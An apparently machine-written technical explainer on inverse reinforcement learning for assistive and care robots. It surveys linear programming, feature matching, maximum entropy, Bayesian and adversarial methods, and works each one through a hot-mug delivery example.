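# Inferring reward functions from human demonstrations for assistive and care robots

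## Reward functions, demonstrations and care robots

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. The input is a record of behaviour, such as a caregiver bringing a drink or a therapist running an exercise session. The output is a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the aim as inferring another agent's hidden preferences so that nobody has to specify them by hand. A robot with this function can plan its own actions, including in situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

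Care robots help people who are old, ill or disabled with daily tasks, exercise or recovery. *Improving the performance of AI-powered Affordable Robotics for Assistive Tasks* (2025) states that 1.3 billion people worldwide live with significant disabilities, and that 46% of Americans aged 75 and over report a disability. It also states that existing robotic systems cost $20,000 to $400,000, many of which take specialist knowledge to program. Teaching by demonstration is attractive because caregivers already know how to do the work, and few write code.

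### Kinds of care robot

Physically assistive robots move objects or touch the body to fetch items, feed and dress people, and guide limbs through rehabilitation exercises. Researchers now collect demonstrations for intimate tasks such as washing a person, which is the subject of *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026). In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), care providers teach the robot.

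With wearable robots, such as powered prosthetic legs and exoskeletons, the wearer and the machine produce each step together, so it can be hard to tell which part of a recorded stride reflects what the wearer wanted.

Socially assistive robots help through speech, gesture and encouragement. One might coach an exercise class or guide a person with dementia through a memory game. Their actions are remarks, prompts and pauses, and a therapist is often the natural person to learn from. The boundary between social and physical assistance is loose, since a robot that brings a drink also has to decide whether to announce itself.

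In all of these settings, the demonstrator (the person whose behaviour the robot observes) may be the care recipient, a caregiver or a therapist. Which one it is matters because IRL recovers, at best, the demonstrator's reward function. For example, a caregiver near the end of a shift may take the quickest way across the room, and the recording alone won't show whether the caregiver or the resident was in a hurry.

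### Why rewards for care are hard to write by hand

Some tasks have a clear reward function. In chess, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to score the result. Driving is also hard to score. Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, points out that a designer would have to list every relevant behaviour and decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

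In care, the right numbers for a reward function also differ from person to person. The goal is often easy to state (the drink arrives, the shirt is on), but *Improving through Interaction* (2026) reviews earlier work on physically assistive robots and concludes that people's preferences about how a robot reaches such goals can significantly affect how efficiently the two work together. In assembly tasks, robots that sorted users into groups and adapted to each group improved efficiency. Other studies in the same review found that users value control over the help they get, and that a fully autonomous assistant can make them feel they have less agency. A reward function that counts only delivered drinks would not measure that loss.

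*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) examines three such preferences: the robot's speed, how often it gives notifications and how far away it stands. None of these has a correct setting that an engineer could look up. Its researchers recruited a small sample of 10 adults, with a mean age of 45, from a physical disability registry. The robot's task was to retrieve objects, approach the user and put the objects down. The researchers left out feeding and complex handovers, and a human operator controlled the robot's arm remotely, so participants could judge the manner of help without also judging a clumsy grip.

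People also differ in what they can do, and their abilities can change within months. Someone with a weak grip may need the robot to put the mug on a table, while someone with a steady hand may find that irritating. A manufacturer could write one compromise reward function for everybody, but it would probably fit most homes somewhat badly.

### A hot mug and two routes

An example with invented numbers makes the formal definitions easier to follow. Someone carries a hot mug across a room to an older person in an armchair by one of two routes. Route A takes 4 moves, 2 of them close to the person's face, while Route B takes 6 moves, none of them close.

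The usual model for a task like this is a Markov decision process (MDP). Arora and Doshi write it as a list of five parts, ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states. A state holds whatever about the situation matters for the next decision, here the positions of the mug and the person.
- A is the set of actions, here single moves in some direction.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. Most moves succeed, but a wheel can catch on a rug.
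- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 1 a spill at the end of the trip counts as much as a spill now. At γ = 0 only the present move counts.

"Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the mug got there.

A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. Its value from a starting state s₀ is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards discounted:

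V^π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

E stands for the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's from every state.

Researchers rarely give each state its own separate reward, because there are too many states. They build the reward out of features, which are measured aspects of a situation such as speed or distance from a person's face. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the expert as someone who maximises a weighted sum of known features:

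R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Each φ is a feature, and each w is a weight that sets how much the feature matters. The mug task has two features, time and closeness. Every move adds one to time, and a move near the face also adds one to closeness. Both features lower the reward, so their weights, w_t for time and w_c for closeness, enter with a minus sign. With γ = 1 and no accidents, the reward of a whole route is minus w_t times the number of moves, minus w_c times the number of moves near the face.

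| Route | Moves | Close moves | Reward of the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | −4w_t − 2w_c |
| B | 6 | 0 | −6w_t |

Route B takes two extra moves but avoids two close ones, so it has the higher reward exactly when w_c is greater than w_t. The robot does not know either weight. A person who dreads hot liquid near their face has a large w_c, and a thirsty person who isn't bothered by it has a small one.

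The robot does have demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁) and so on, that a person produces while doing the task. In Arora and Doshi's formulation, the IRL problem is to find the reward function that best explains a set of demonstrations, given an MDP with the reward missing. For the mug, this means finding values for w_t and w_c from the layout of the room, the two features and a recording of someone walking route B.

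To find the reward function that "best explains" a demonstration, the robot needs a behavioural model, an assumed link between what the demonstrator wants and does. The simplest model assumes that people always act optimally. Even if they did, a single trip along route B would show only that w_c is at least as large as w_t, which is true of many pairs of weights.

### Other ways to get the mug carried

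A designer could skip the demonstrations, choose w_t and w_c by hand, and let the robot find a good policy by trial and error. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, list the drawbacks: rewards are difficult to design, the optimisation can exploit a flawed reward in unintended ways, and exploration can be costly or unsafe. A standard illustration of a flawed reward is a vacuum robot that earns points for each act of cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Trial and error with a hot mug beside someone's face is unacceptable, though a simulator can take over some of the practice. Hand-written rewards are still often adequate, and Arora and Doshi note that a rough specification is enough in many domains. Care has many conflicting aims,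 however, and they note that trouble starts when several such aims need a delicate balance.

Behavioural cloning does not use a reward function. Instead, the robot uses the demonstrations to learn a function that predicts what the demonstrator would do in a given state. This is simple and often effective. Its best-known weakness is covariate shift, in which small prediction errors lead the robot into situations the demonstrations never covered, where its predictions get worse and take it even further from them. One remedy is the DAgger algorithm, in which the robot acts, an expert says what they would have done in each state it reached, and the robot retrains on the answers. This works, but in a care setting it takes up the time of the caregiver the robot was supposed to relieve.

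The main argument for recovering a reward instead is that it should still apply when the surroundings change. If someone moves the armchair, a cloned sequence of turns may lead to the wrong place, whereas the robot can use the same w_t and w_c to plan a new route. The evidence is mixed. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022) describes a 2013 comparison by Piot, Geist and Pietquin. When the reward was complicated and the environment stayed the same, estimating the reward added error and direct copying did better. When the reward was simple or the environment's dynamics changed, IRL did clearly better. The same researchers later found that IRL could also do better with complicated rewards if it had a good representation of the reward and of how the environment behaves. For a fixed feeding station that repeats one motion, cloning may well be the better choice,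 but the case for IRL is stronger in a home where furniture and routines change.

A robot can also infer a reward function from comparisons. The person sees two robot behaviours, say one approach along each route, and picks the one they prefer. The great advantage in care is that people can judge behaviours they can't perform. A person with paralysis can't demonstrate how to carry a mug across a room but can still have firm views about how a robot should do it. Each answer carries little information, so the person has to answer many questions. Reducing that effort is a stated goal of *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, which has users give feedback in ordinary language.

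Researchers in this area use terms inconsistently. Gammelli and colleagues use "imitation learning" for both cloning and IRL, while Rawat and Rust use it for copying alone and contrast it with IRL. "Apprenticeship learning" usually means learning to perform as well as the expert, whether or not the method first infers a reward function.

### Origins

The idea of inferring goals from behaviour arose separately in at least two fields before machine learning adopted it. In control engineering, optimal control finds the best policy for a given cost function (a reward with the sign reversed), while inverse optimal control starts from the policy and looks for the cost function. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) traces inverse optimal control to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 gave a necessary and sufficient condition for a linear control rule to be optimal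 for a given problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Adams and colleagues argue that inverse optimal control and IRL began as separate subjects and have since become nearly indistinguishable, though Arora and Doshi still distinguish between them.

Economists also infer payoffs from observed decisions, and they call the general approach structural estimation. In 1987, John Rust studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who managed a bus fleet in Madison, Wisconsin, and chose each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Rust used those decisions to estimate the payoffs that Zurcher was most likely maximising. The course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1* now teach this work as both dynamic discrete choice and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, observes that the two communities have been working on exactly the same probabilistic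 model, but they interpret it differently. When a person acts differently on two days in the same recorded situation, economists attribute the difference to something the person saw that was not recorded, whereas IRL researchers usually build the randomness into the policy itself.

Stuart Russell posed the machine-learning version of the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). The task is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given its behaviour over time in varying circumstances, measurements of the information it receives, and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell presented the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They hoped to model how humans and animals learn, and to give artificial agents a reward function to act on. Early successes were outside care. One system learned an expert pilot's preferences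 over 24 features and used them to fly a model helicopter through advanced manoeuvres.

The largest published application of reward inference that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. A care robot in one person's home will have far fewer demonstrations, perhaps a few dozen, and they may come from several caregivers with different habits.

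## How algorithms infer a reward from demonstrations

IRL methods differ in how they model the demonstrator's behaviour. The oldest assume the demonstrator acts optimally. Most later ones assume a noisily rational demonstrator, who picks better options more often than worse ones. The same ten mug deliveries can give different weights under the two assumptions.

Most of the methods share a loop, which Arora and Doshi set out as a template. The algorithm guesses a reward function, solves the MDP to find out how someone with that reward would behave, compares this behaviour with the demonstrations, adjusts the guess and repeats. Solving the MDP takes the most computation, because it happens on every pass and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a state. For example, a robot arm with seven joints has ten million states if each joint angle is rounded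 to one of ten values.

### Linear programming for an optimal demonstrator

If a demonstrator is optimal, then in no state would a different action have been better. Ng and Russell turned this into a condition on the reward function, and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state and that the robot knows the demonstrator's whole policy π. The value of taking action a in state s, and following π from then on, is

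Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The policy is optimal exactly when no action has a higher Q than the one π picks, in any state. R(s) is the same for every action, so it cancels, which leaves a comparison of where the actions lead:

Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′) ≥ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′), for every s and a

V^π still depends on the unknown reward, but in a simple way. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities when the person follows π, and P_a the matrix when they take action a everywhere. Then V^π = R + γP_πV^π, which rearranges to V^π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives Ng and Russell's condition:

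(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a

R is the only unknown here, so this is a list of linear inequalities in R, one for each state and alternative action. A reward function can explain the policy if and only if it satisfies all of them.

For the mug, the inequalities reduce to the earlier condition w_c ≥ w_t, which even w_t = w_c = 0 satisfies. Someone with an all-zero reward doesn't care what happens, so every route, including B, is optimal for them. Ng and Russell use the term "degeneracy" to describe how many rewards fit the same demonstration.

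Their remedy, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is to prefer rewards that separate the demonstrated policy from the others as sharply as possible. In each state, the algorithm measures the gap between the Q of the demonstrated action and the Q of the next-best action, and it looks for the reward with the largest total gap. Two further ingredients make this workable:

- A cap, |R(s)| ≤ R_max. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list the lack of a bound as the first problem to fix. Without one, multiplying every reward by ten would make every gap ten times larger, and the search would never end.
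- A penalty, λ Σ |R(s)|, which pushes most rewards to exactly zero and so favours simple explanations.

The result is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) treats the same task as a convex optimisation problem, a broader class in which any locally best solution is also the best overall.

In the mug example, suppose both weights must lie between 0 and 1. The gap between the routes is 2(w_c − w_t), which is largest at w_c = 1 and w_t = 0. Adding a penalty of λ(w_t + w_c) leaves this answer unchanged if λ is below 2 and makes both weights zero if λ is above 2. So the program returns weights for either a person who cares about nothing or a person who doesn't mind how long the drink takes. A robot planning with the second set of weights would accept a detour of any length to avoid a single move near the face. One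 trip along route B is no evidence that the person wants this, and the program returns those weights only because it favors large gaps.

In a continuous world, it is also impossible to write down an inequality for every state. The Brown slides list the usual workarounds, which are to sample some of the inequalities, build the reward from features, cap the size of the feature weights, and replace the hard inequalities with a penalty for breaking them. The penalty helps when no feature weights make the demonstrator exactly optimal. Even with these changes, the slides describe the original algorithm as an important first step but not a very practical one.

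### Matching feature counts

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng found a way to sidestep degeneracy when the goal is only to perform as well as the expert. They define a policy's feature expectations as the total of each feature that the policy can expect to collect, with later amounts discounted:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀, a₀) + γ φ(s₁, a₁) + γ² φ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy π is w · μ(π), the sum of each weight times the policy's expected total for that feature. Two policies with the same feature expectations μ therefore have the same value under any weights, including the demonstrator's. This means a robot that matches the demonstrator's μ does as well as the demonstrator without knowing w.

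Their algorithm looks for such a policy in a loop:

1. Pick any policy and work out its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with total length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. If t is smaller than a tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the optimal policy for these weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

In the mug example, route A has feature expectations (4, 2) and the demonstrated route B has (6, 0). Suppose the robot could also wander for 20 moves before delivering the mug, never close to the face, which gives (20, 0). The loop starts with route A. The weights that favour B over A most strongly are w_t = −0.71 and w_c = 0.71. Since the weights in this example are costs, a negative w_t rewards extra moves, so the optimal policy is to wander. On the second pass, the weights must favour B over both A and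 wandering, and the best choice is w_t = 0.12 and w_c = 0.99. Route B is now optimal. Its feature expectations match the demonstration's exactly, so the loop stops.

Without the wandering option, the loop would have stopped one pass earlier, and the robot would have copied the demonstrator perfectly while holding a reward function that favors slow deliveries. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee covers performance and that the algorithm need not recover the true reward. That guarantee is enough for a robot that stays in the same room doing the same job, but the inferred reward is a poor basis for telling a family what their mother prefers.

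The guarantee itself is precise. If the robot's feature expectations are within ε of the demonstrator's, its total reward is within ε too, for any true weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Abbeel and Ng also show how many demonstrations are enough to make this work with probability at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features. With two features, a 5% chance of failure and a tolerance of 10% of the largest possible total reward, the formula gives about 1,750 demonstrations. That is far more than any caregiver will provide, but it is a worst-case figure and fewer may be enough. The formula depends on the number of features but not the number of states, so a larger home doesn't in itself require more demonstrations. If the features miss something the demonstrator cares about, such as how full the mug is, the extra loss is at most proportional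 to the size of what they miss.

Abbeel and Ng tested the loop above on 128-by-128 grids divided into 64 regions, in which 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. They compared the loop with a simpler version that replaces the optimisation in step 2 with a geometric projection. Both approached the expert's feature expectations at similar speeds, but the simpler version was slightly faster.

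Now suppose the caregiver takes route B on 8 of 10 deliveries. The average counts are 5.6 moves and 0.4 close moves, which neither route matches on its own. Abbeel and Ng's method can still match them by mixing policies, with the robot randomly choosing B with probability 0.8 before each trip. But an optimal demonstrator would use both routes only if w_c = w_t, which makes the caregiver indifferent between them. This equality doesn't explain why the split was 8 to 2 rather than 5 to 5.

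### Margins with slack

One response to inconsistent demonstrations is to keep the optimality inequalities but let the demonstrator break some of them at a price. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a modern version. Let V(s) be the value of following the demonstrated action in state s and afterwards. For every other action a, the program requires

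V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + 1 − ξ(s, a)

The 1 is the margin by which the demonstrated action must beat the alternative, and the slack ξ(s, a) is the amount by which it falls short. The algorithm minimizes a combination of the size of the weights and the total slack, with a constant C setting the trade-off between them. An all-zero reward no longer satisfies the inequalities without slack, because it turns each one into 0 ≥ 1 − ξ(s, a), which requires a slack of at least 1.

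Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff and colleagues introduced in 2006, requires a larger margin between the demonstration and an alternative the more the two differ. A path a few centimetres to one side of the caregiver's only has to score slightly worse, while a path over the resident's lap has to score much worse. LEARCH, a later method from the same group, adjusts a map of costs directly. On each pass, it finds the lowest-cost path under the current map, raises the costs where that path strays from the demonstration, and lowers them along the demonstrated path.

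In the mug example, slack only partly solves the problem, because the learned weights don't reflect the size of the majority. Suppose each trip along B adds the constraint that B must beat A by at least 1, so that 2(w_c − w_t) ≥ 1, and each trip along A adds the constraint that A must beat B by at least 1. With 8 trips along B, 2 along A and C = 1, the best answer is w_c − w_t = 0.5. The answer is the same with 10 or 6 trips along B. In each case, the majority route wins by the required margin.

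Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2010. Margin methods require the demonstration to score higher than every alternative by a fixed margin, but real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the features inevitably miss things the expert cared about.

### Maximum entropy and the noisily rational demonstrator

Maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, gives every trajectory τ a probability P(τ). Let φ(τ) be the total feature counts along a trajectory, and φ̄ their average over the demonstrations. The probabilities should reproduce φ̄. In a room with more than two routes, many different sets of probabilities would do so, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The reasoning is that any less spread-out choice would build in assumptions that the data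 don't require. In symbols, the algorithm maximises

−Σ P(τ) log P(τ), subject to Σ P(τ) = 1 and Σ P(τ) φ(τ) = φ̄

The standard way to solve this is to attach a multiplier to each constraint, ν to the first and a vector w to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + ν + w · φ(τ) = 0

Solving for P(τ) gives

P(τ) = exp(w · φ(τ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · φ(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers w turn out to play the role of reward weights. A trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so a route that is better by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely, and two equally good routes are equally likely. This is the noisily rational demonstrator. The formula as written assumes that actions have certain outcomes.

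To find w, the algorithm maximises the probability of the demonstrations. The average log-probability is w · φ̄ − log Z(w), and its gradient is

φ̄ − Σ P(τ) φ(τ)

or observed feature counts minus expected ones. If the demonstrator makes more close moves than the current weights predict, the algorithm raises the reward for close moves. It stops when the two sets of counts agree, which is Abbeel and Ng's matching condition again. The difference is that the probabilities are now unique, and the log-probability has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

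In the mug example there are only two trajectories, so the calculation fits on a few lines:

P(B) = exp(−6w_t) / (exp(−6w_t) + exp(−4w_t − 2w_c)) = 1 / (1 + exp(2w_t − 2w_c))

If the caregiver takes B on 8 of 10 deliveries, P(B) should be 0.8. That requires exp(2w_t − 2w_c) = 0.25, so 2(w_c − w_t) = ln 4 = 1.386 and w_c − w_t = 0.693.

The gradient search starts with both weights at zero, which makes the routes equally likely. The expected counts are then 5 moves and 1 close move, while the observed counts are 5.6 and 0.4. Because the caregiver makes more moves and fewer close moves than expected, the first update lowers the cost of a move and raises the cost of closeness. With a step size of 0.5, the new weights are w_t = −0.3 and w_c = 0.3. P(B) is now 0.77, the expected counts are 5.54 and 0.46, and the next correction is about a tenth as large. The weights converge to w_t = −0.347 and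 w_c = 0.347, a difference of 0.693. Starting from different weights would lead to a different pair with the same difference, because the data from this room determine only that difference.

Unlike the margin method, maximum entropy uses the size of the majority:

| Deliveries along B, out of 10 | w_c − w_t, margin with slack | w_c − w_t, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.203 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.424 |
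| 8 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1.099 |
| 10 | 0.5 | no finite value |

In the last row, the caregiver always takes B, so a larger difference always fits slightly better and the estimate grows without limit. In practice, the algorithm needs a penalty on large weights or some prior knowledge about them. The estimates in the other rows are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. With ten deliveries, the standard error on 0.693 is about 0.40, so the 95% interval is roughly −0.08 to 1.47. This just includes zero, which would mean the caregiver has no preference between the routes. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many deliveries.

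Real tasks have far too many trajectories to list, so the algorithm works state by state. A backward pass, from the end of the task to the start, computes the value of each state and the probability of each action. A forward pass then computes the expected number of visits to each state, which gives the expected feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues applied the approach to the route choices of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. According to Rawat and Rust, it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths held back for testing.

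Course slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a task much closer to the mug example, in which a robot arm has to carry a cup upright without passing over electronics such as a laptop. The reward uses about 95 yes-or-no features, including distance to objects, the orientation of the gripper, the direction of approach to the goal, and whether an object is electronic. An arm can follow infinitely many paths, so the method samples a finite network of them, maps the demonstrations onto it, and runs maximum entropy inference there. A second optimiser then smooths the resulting path. Someone still had to think of the electronics feature in advance. An algorithm that only measured distance could have learned to avoid the laptop's position, but not to avoid laptops in general.

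### Random outcomes and causal entropy

When actions have uncertain outcomes, a common way to adapt the formula for P(τ) is to multiply exp(reward) by the probability of the chance events along the trajectory. Unfortunately, this implies that the demonstrator can partly control how those events turn out.

Suppose a shortcut crosses a rug, with a 1 in 10 chance of a spill that carries a 10-point penalty. The average loss from taking the shortcut is 1 point. The adapted formula gives the shortcut a total weight of 0.9 × exp(0) + 0.1 × exp(−10), which is almost exactly 0.9, the same weight as a certain loss of only 0.105 points. If the spill penalty were 1,000 points, the equivalent certain loss would still be 0.105. The model therefore predicts that people will readily take very bad gambles, so when a caregiver sensibly walks around the rug, no spill penalty, however large, can fully explain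 that choice.

Ziebart and colleagues fixed this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy. The causal version only counts the randomness in the person's choices, given what they have seen so far, and leaves out the randomness of the world. The same kind of derivation then leads to three equations:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summing over actions

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

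The first equation averages over outcomes before exponentiating, so the shortcut over the rug is now penalized by the correct 1 point. The second is a "soft" version of taking the best action. When one action is far better than the rest, V is almost equal to that action's Q, and when two actions tie at 5, V is 5 + log 2, about 5.69. The third gives the probability of each action. If outcomes are certain, as in the two-route mug example, the causal and original versions agree and the answer is still 0.693.

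Since wheels slip and people lean forward without warning, the causal version is the safer default for a care robot. However, the robot needs good estimates of the transition probabilities. If it underestimates the risk of crossing the rug, it will attribute the caregiver's detour to a strong aversion to spills.

### Bayesian IRL

The methods so far return one set of weights. Bayesian IRL returns a probability for every candidate reward function. In the paper that introduced it in 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine prior knowledge with the evidence from the expert's actions. The prior, p(R), says how plausible each reward function is before any demonstrations. The likelihood says how probable the demonstrations D would be if R were true:

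p(D | R) = Π exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′))

The product runs over every state and action in the demonstrations, and each sum runs over the actions a′ available in that state. Q* is the value of taking an action and then acting optimally. The coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better action: at β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfection. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior:

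p(R | D) = p(D | R) p(R) / p(D)

Bayesian inference can be applied to the mug example with β = 1 and two candidate rewards, each with a prior probability of one half. Under the first, the person is indifferent, so w_c − w_t = 0 and P(B) = 0.5. Under the second, they mind having the mug near their face, with w_c − w_t = 0.693 and P(B) = 0.8. After one trip along B, the probability that they mind is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 62%. After 8 trips along B and 2 along A, it is 87%. After ten trips along B, the case where the maximum entropy estimate failed, it is 99%.

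After ten deliveries with an 8 to 2 split, the robot should still allow a 13% chance that the person doesn't mind at all, which a single estimate of 0.693 would not show.

The prior can also help explain other methods. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's margin method finds the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and so favours rewards that are mostly zero. This helps explain the odd result on the mug, where w_t was exactly zero.

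The likelihood uses Q*, which assumes that the person will act perfectly from the next step onwards, even though the same formula lets them make a mistake at every step. Rawat and Rust note that this has a side effect called label bias. A path with many forks loses some probability at each one, so a path with few forks looks more likely even when the two have equal rewards. The soft values of causal entropy avoid this because V(s) accounts for all the later options.

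The bigger obstacle has been computation. The posterior has no formula except in a few special cases, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it. The sampler proposes a change to the reward, computes the new Q*, and keeps or rejects the change depending on how well it explains the data. Every proposal involves solving an MDP, and a usable approximation of the posterior takes thousands of samples.

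Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most of this work by turning the problem around. Getting from a reward to Q* requires solving the MDP, but getting from Q* to the reward takes one step:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

QVIRL trains a neural network to output a mean and a spread for each Q* value, along with how the values vary together, and then converts these into a distribution over rewards. A well-calibrated method's 90% intervals should contain the true reward in about 90% of states. In tests on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with five short demonstrations on each, QVIRL's intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 89% for a slow sampling method and only 52% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method.

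QVIRL is also the first Bayesian IRL method that learns from raw pixels. With 20 demonstrations of each of two Atari games, it averaged 19.7 points at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives a single estimate, averaged 20.0 and 740, so QVIRL performed nearly as well on these games while also estimating its own uncertainty. However, the Atari demonstrations came from an artificial player that chose its actions by the same formula QVIRL assumes. A caregiver is unlikely to follow that formula so closely.

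### Neural and adversarial methods

A weighted sum of features can only include what its designer thought to measure, and it adds each feature's effect separately. If closeness bothers someone only when the mug is full, separate weights for closeness and fullness can't capture that, but a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a reward can.

Maximum entropy IRL extends to neural networks with little change. Wulfmeier and colleagues kept the same objective and replaced w · φ with the network's output. For each state, the algorithm compares how often the demonstrator went there with how often the model predicts they would, then adjusts the network by backpropagation to shrink the difference. Arora and Doshi point out that a network usually has far more parameters than a set of feature weights, and that learning them takes more demonstrations. With ten recordings, a large network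 could give a high reward to the exact spots where the caregiver happened to walk.

Solving the MDP on every pass also takes a lot of computation. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, avoids this by running only a few steps of policy improvement for each update of the reward. It samples trajectories from the policy it is improving, and reweights them to correct for the fact that the policy isn't yet optimal.

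Adversarial methods train two systems against each other. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), by Ho and Ermon, a discriminator estimates the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator. The robot's policy is trained to produce behaviour that the discriminator can't distinguish from the demonstrations. Toussaint (2024), in *Inverse RL*, notes the similarity to the margin approach. Abbeel and Ng's loop also alternates between finding a reward that separates the expert from the policies so far and finding a new policy that does well on that reward.

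GAIL is a way to get a policy, and a poor way to get a reward. If training succeeds completely, the robot and the demonstrator visit the same states and take the same actions equally often, and the best the discriminator can do is answer 0.5 everywhere. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), by Fu, Luo and Levine, gives the discriminator more structure so that a reward survives:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

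The network g is meant to represent the reward, and h the long-run value of being in a state. After training, the robot keeps g and discards h. The proof that g matches the true reward, up to a constant, assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome and that the reward depends only on the state. Care tasks often violate both assumptions, since a person can move at any time and it may matter how the robot reaches a position as well as where it ends up.

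These methods need data from the robot's own practice as well as demonstrations. GAIL doesn't need the transition probabilities, but it needs a large number of practice runs instead. Rawat and Rust quote a warning that an algorithm's early decisions can have serious consequences when people are part of the environment. For example, a robot that practises carrying hot drinks next to someone could scald them. Practising in a simulator solves the safety problem, but it requires a simulated resident who reaches, flinches and falls asleep realistically. For a robot with a few dozen demonstrations in one home, a maximum entropy or Bayesian method with a handful of well-chosen features is probably still the better choice.

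### Soft Q-learning and dynamic discrete choice

In the economists' story, inconsistent behaviour comes from something the observer didn't record. A dynamic discrete choice model adds this to the reward as an extra term, and the person always picks the action with the highest total:

reward = R(s, a) + ε(a)

The term ε(a) might represent a wet patch on the floor or a chair that a visitor left in the way. Economists usually assume that the ε terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail of high values. If the distribution has a mean of zero and a scale of 1, this assumption gives exactly the causal entropy equations: the average of the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a) is log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), and the probability that an outside observer sees action a is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

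Soft Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, reaches the same result in a different way. It adds a bonus to the robot's reward for keeping its policy random, so that the robot keeps exploring. Rawat and Rust show that this entropy bonus equals the average value of the economists' unseen ε terms.

The estimate for the mug is therefore 0.693 under either explanation of the caregiver's two trips along route A, but the robot should act differently depending on which is true. If the trips were mistakes, the robot should always take route B. If the caregiver had good reasons on those two days, the robot should sometimes take A too, and a better sensor might reveal when.

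Economists have also spent decades making the estimation cheaper. One of their main tools, which Hotz and Miller published in 1993, gets rid of the repeated solving of the MDP. The researcher first tabulates how often people take each action in each state, and then uses the fact that

log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

For the mug, log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386 = 2(w_c − w_t), so the algorithm gets w_c − w_t = 0.693 without a loop. In larger problems, it uses the observed frequencies in place of the policy it would otherwise have to compute on every pass. This works poorly when there is little data. If the caregiver passed through a doorway only twice, the frequencies observed there are almost useless, and their errors carry over into the reward.

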